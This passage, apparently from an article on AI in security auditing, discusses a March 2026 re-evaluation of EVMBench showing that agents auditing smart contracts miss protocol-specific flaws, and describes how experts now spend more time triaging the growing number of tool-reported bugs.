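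*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) supports a similar division of work in another field, AI audits of smart contracts, which are programs that control assets on a blockchain. It recommended that agents find the easier flaws so that people could concentrate on those that depend on a particular protocol's rules, which the agents consistently missed. Its conclusion that fully autonomous scanning wasn't yet viable is now too pessimistic about precision, which has since improved, but that improvement doesn't show whether agents still miss the protocol-specific flaws.

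As tools report more real flaws, experts spend more of their time deciding which to repair first. Guido says the bottleneck at Trail of Bits has moved from finding bugs to judging which ones matter. For an agent framework, an expert might group 30 reports caused by the same missing identity check, have the developers add the check, and then rerun the tools to see which reports remain.
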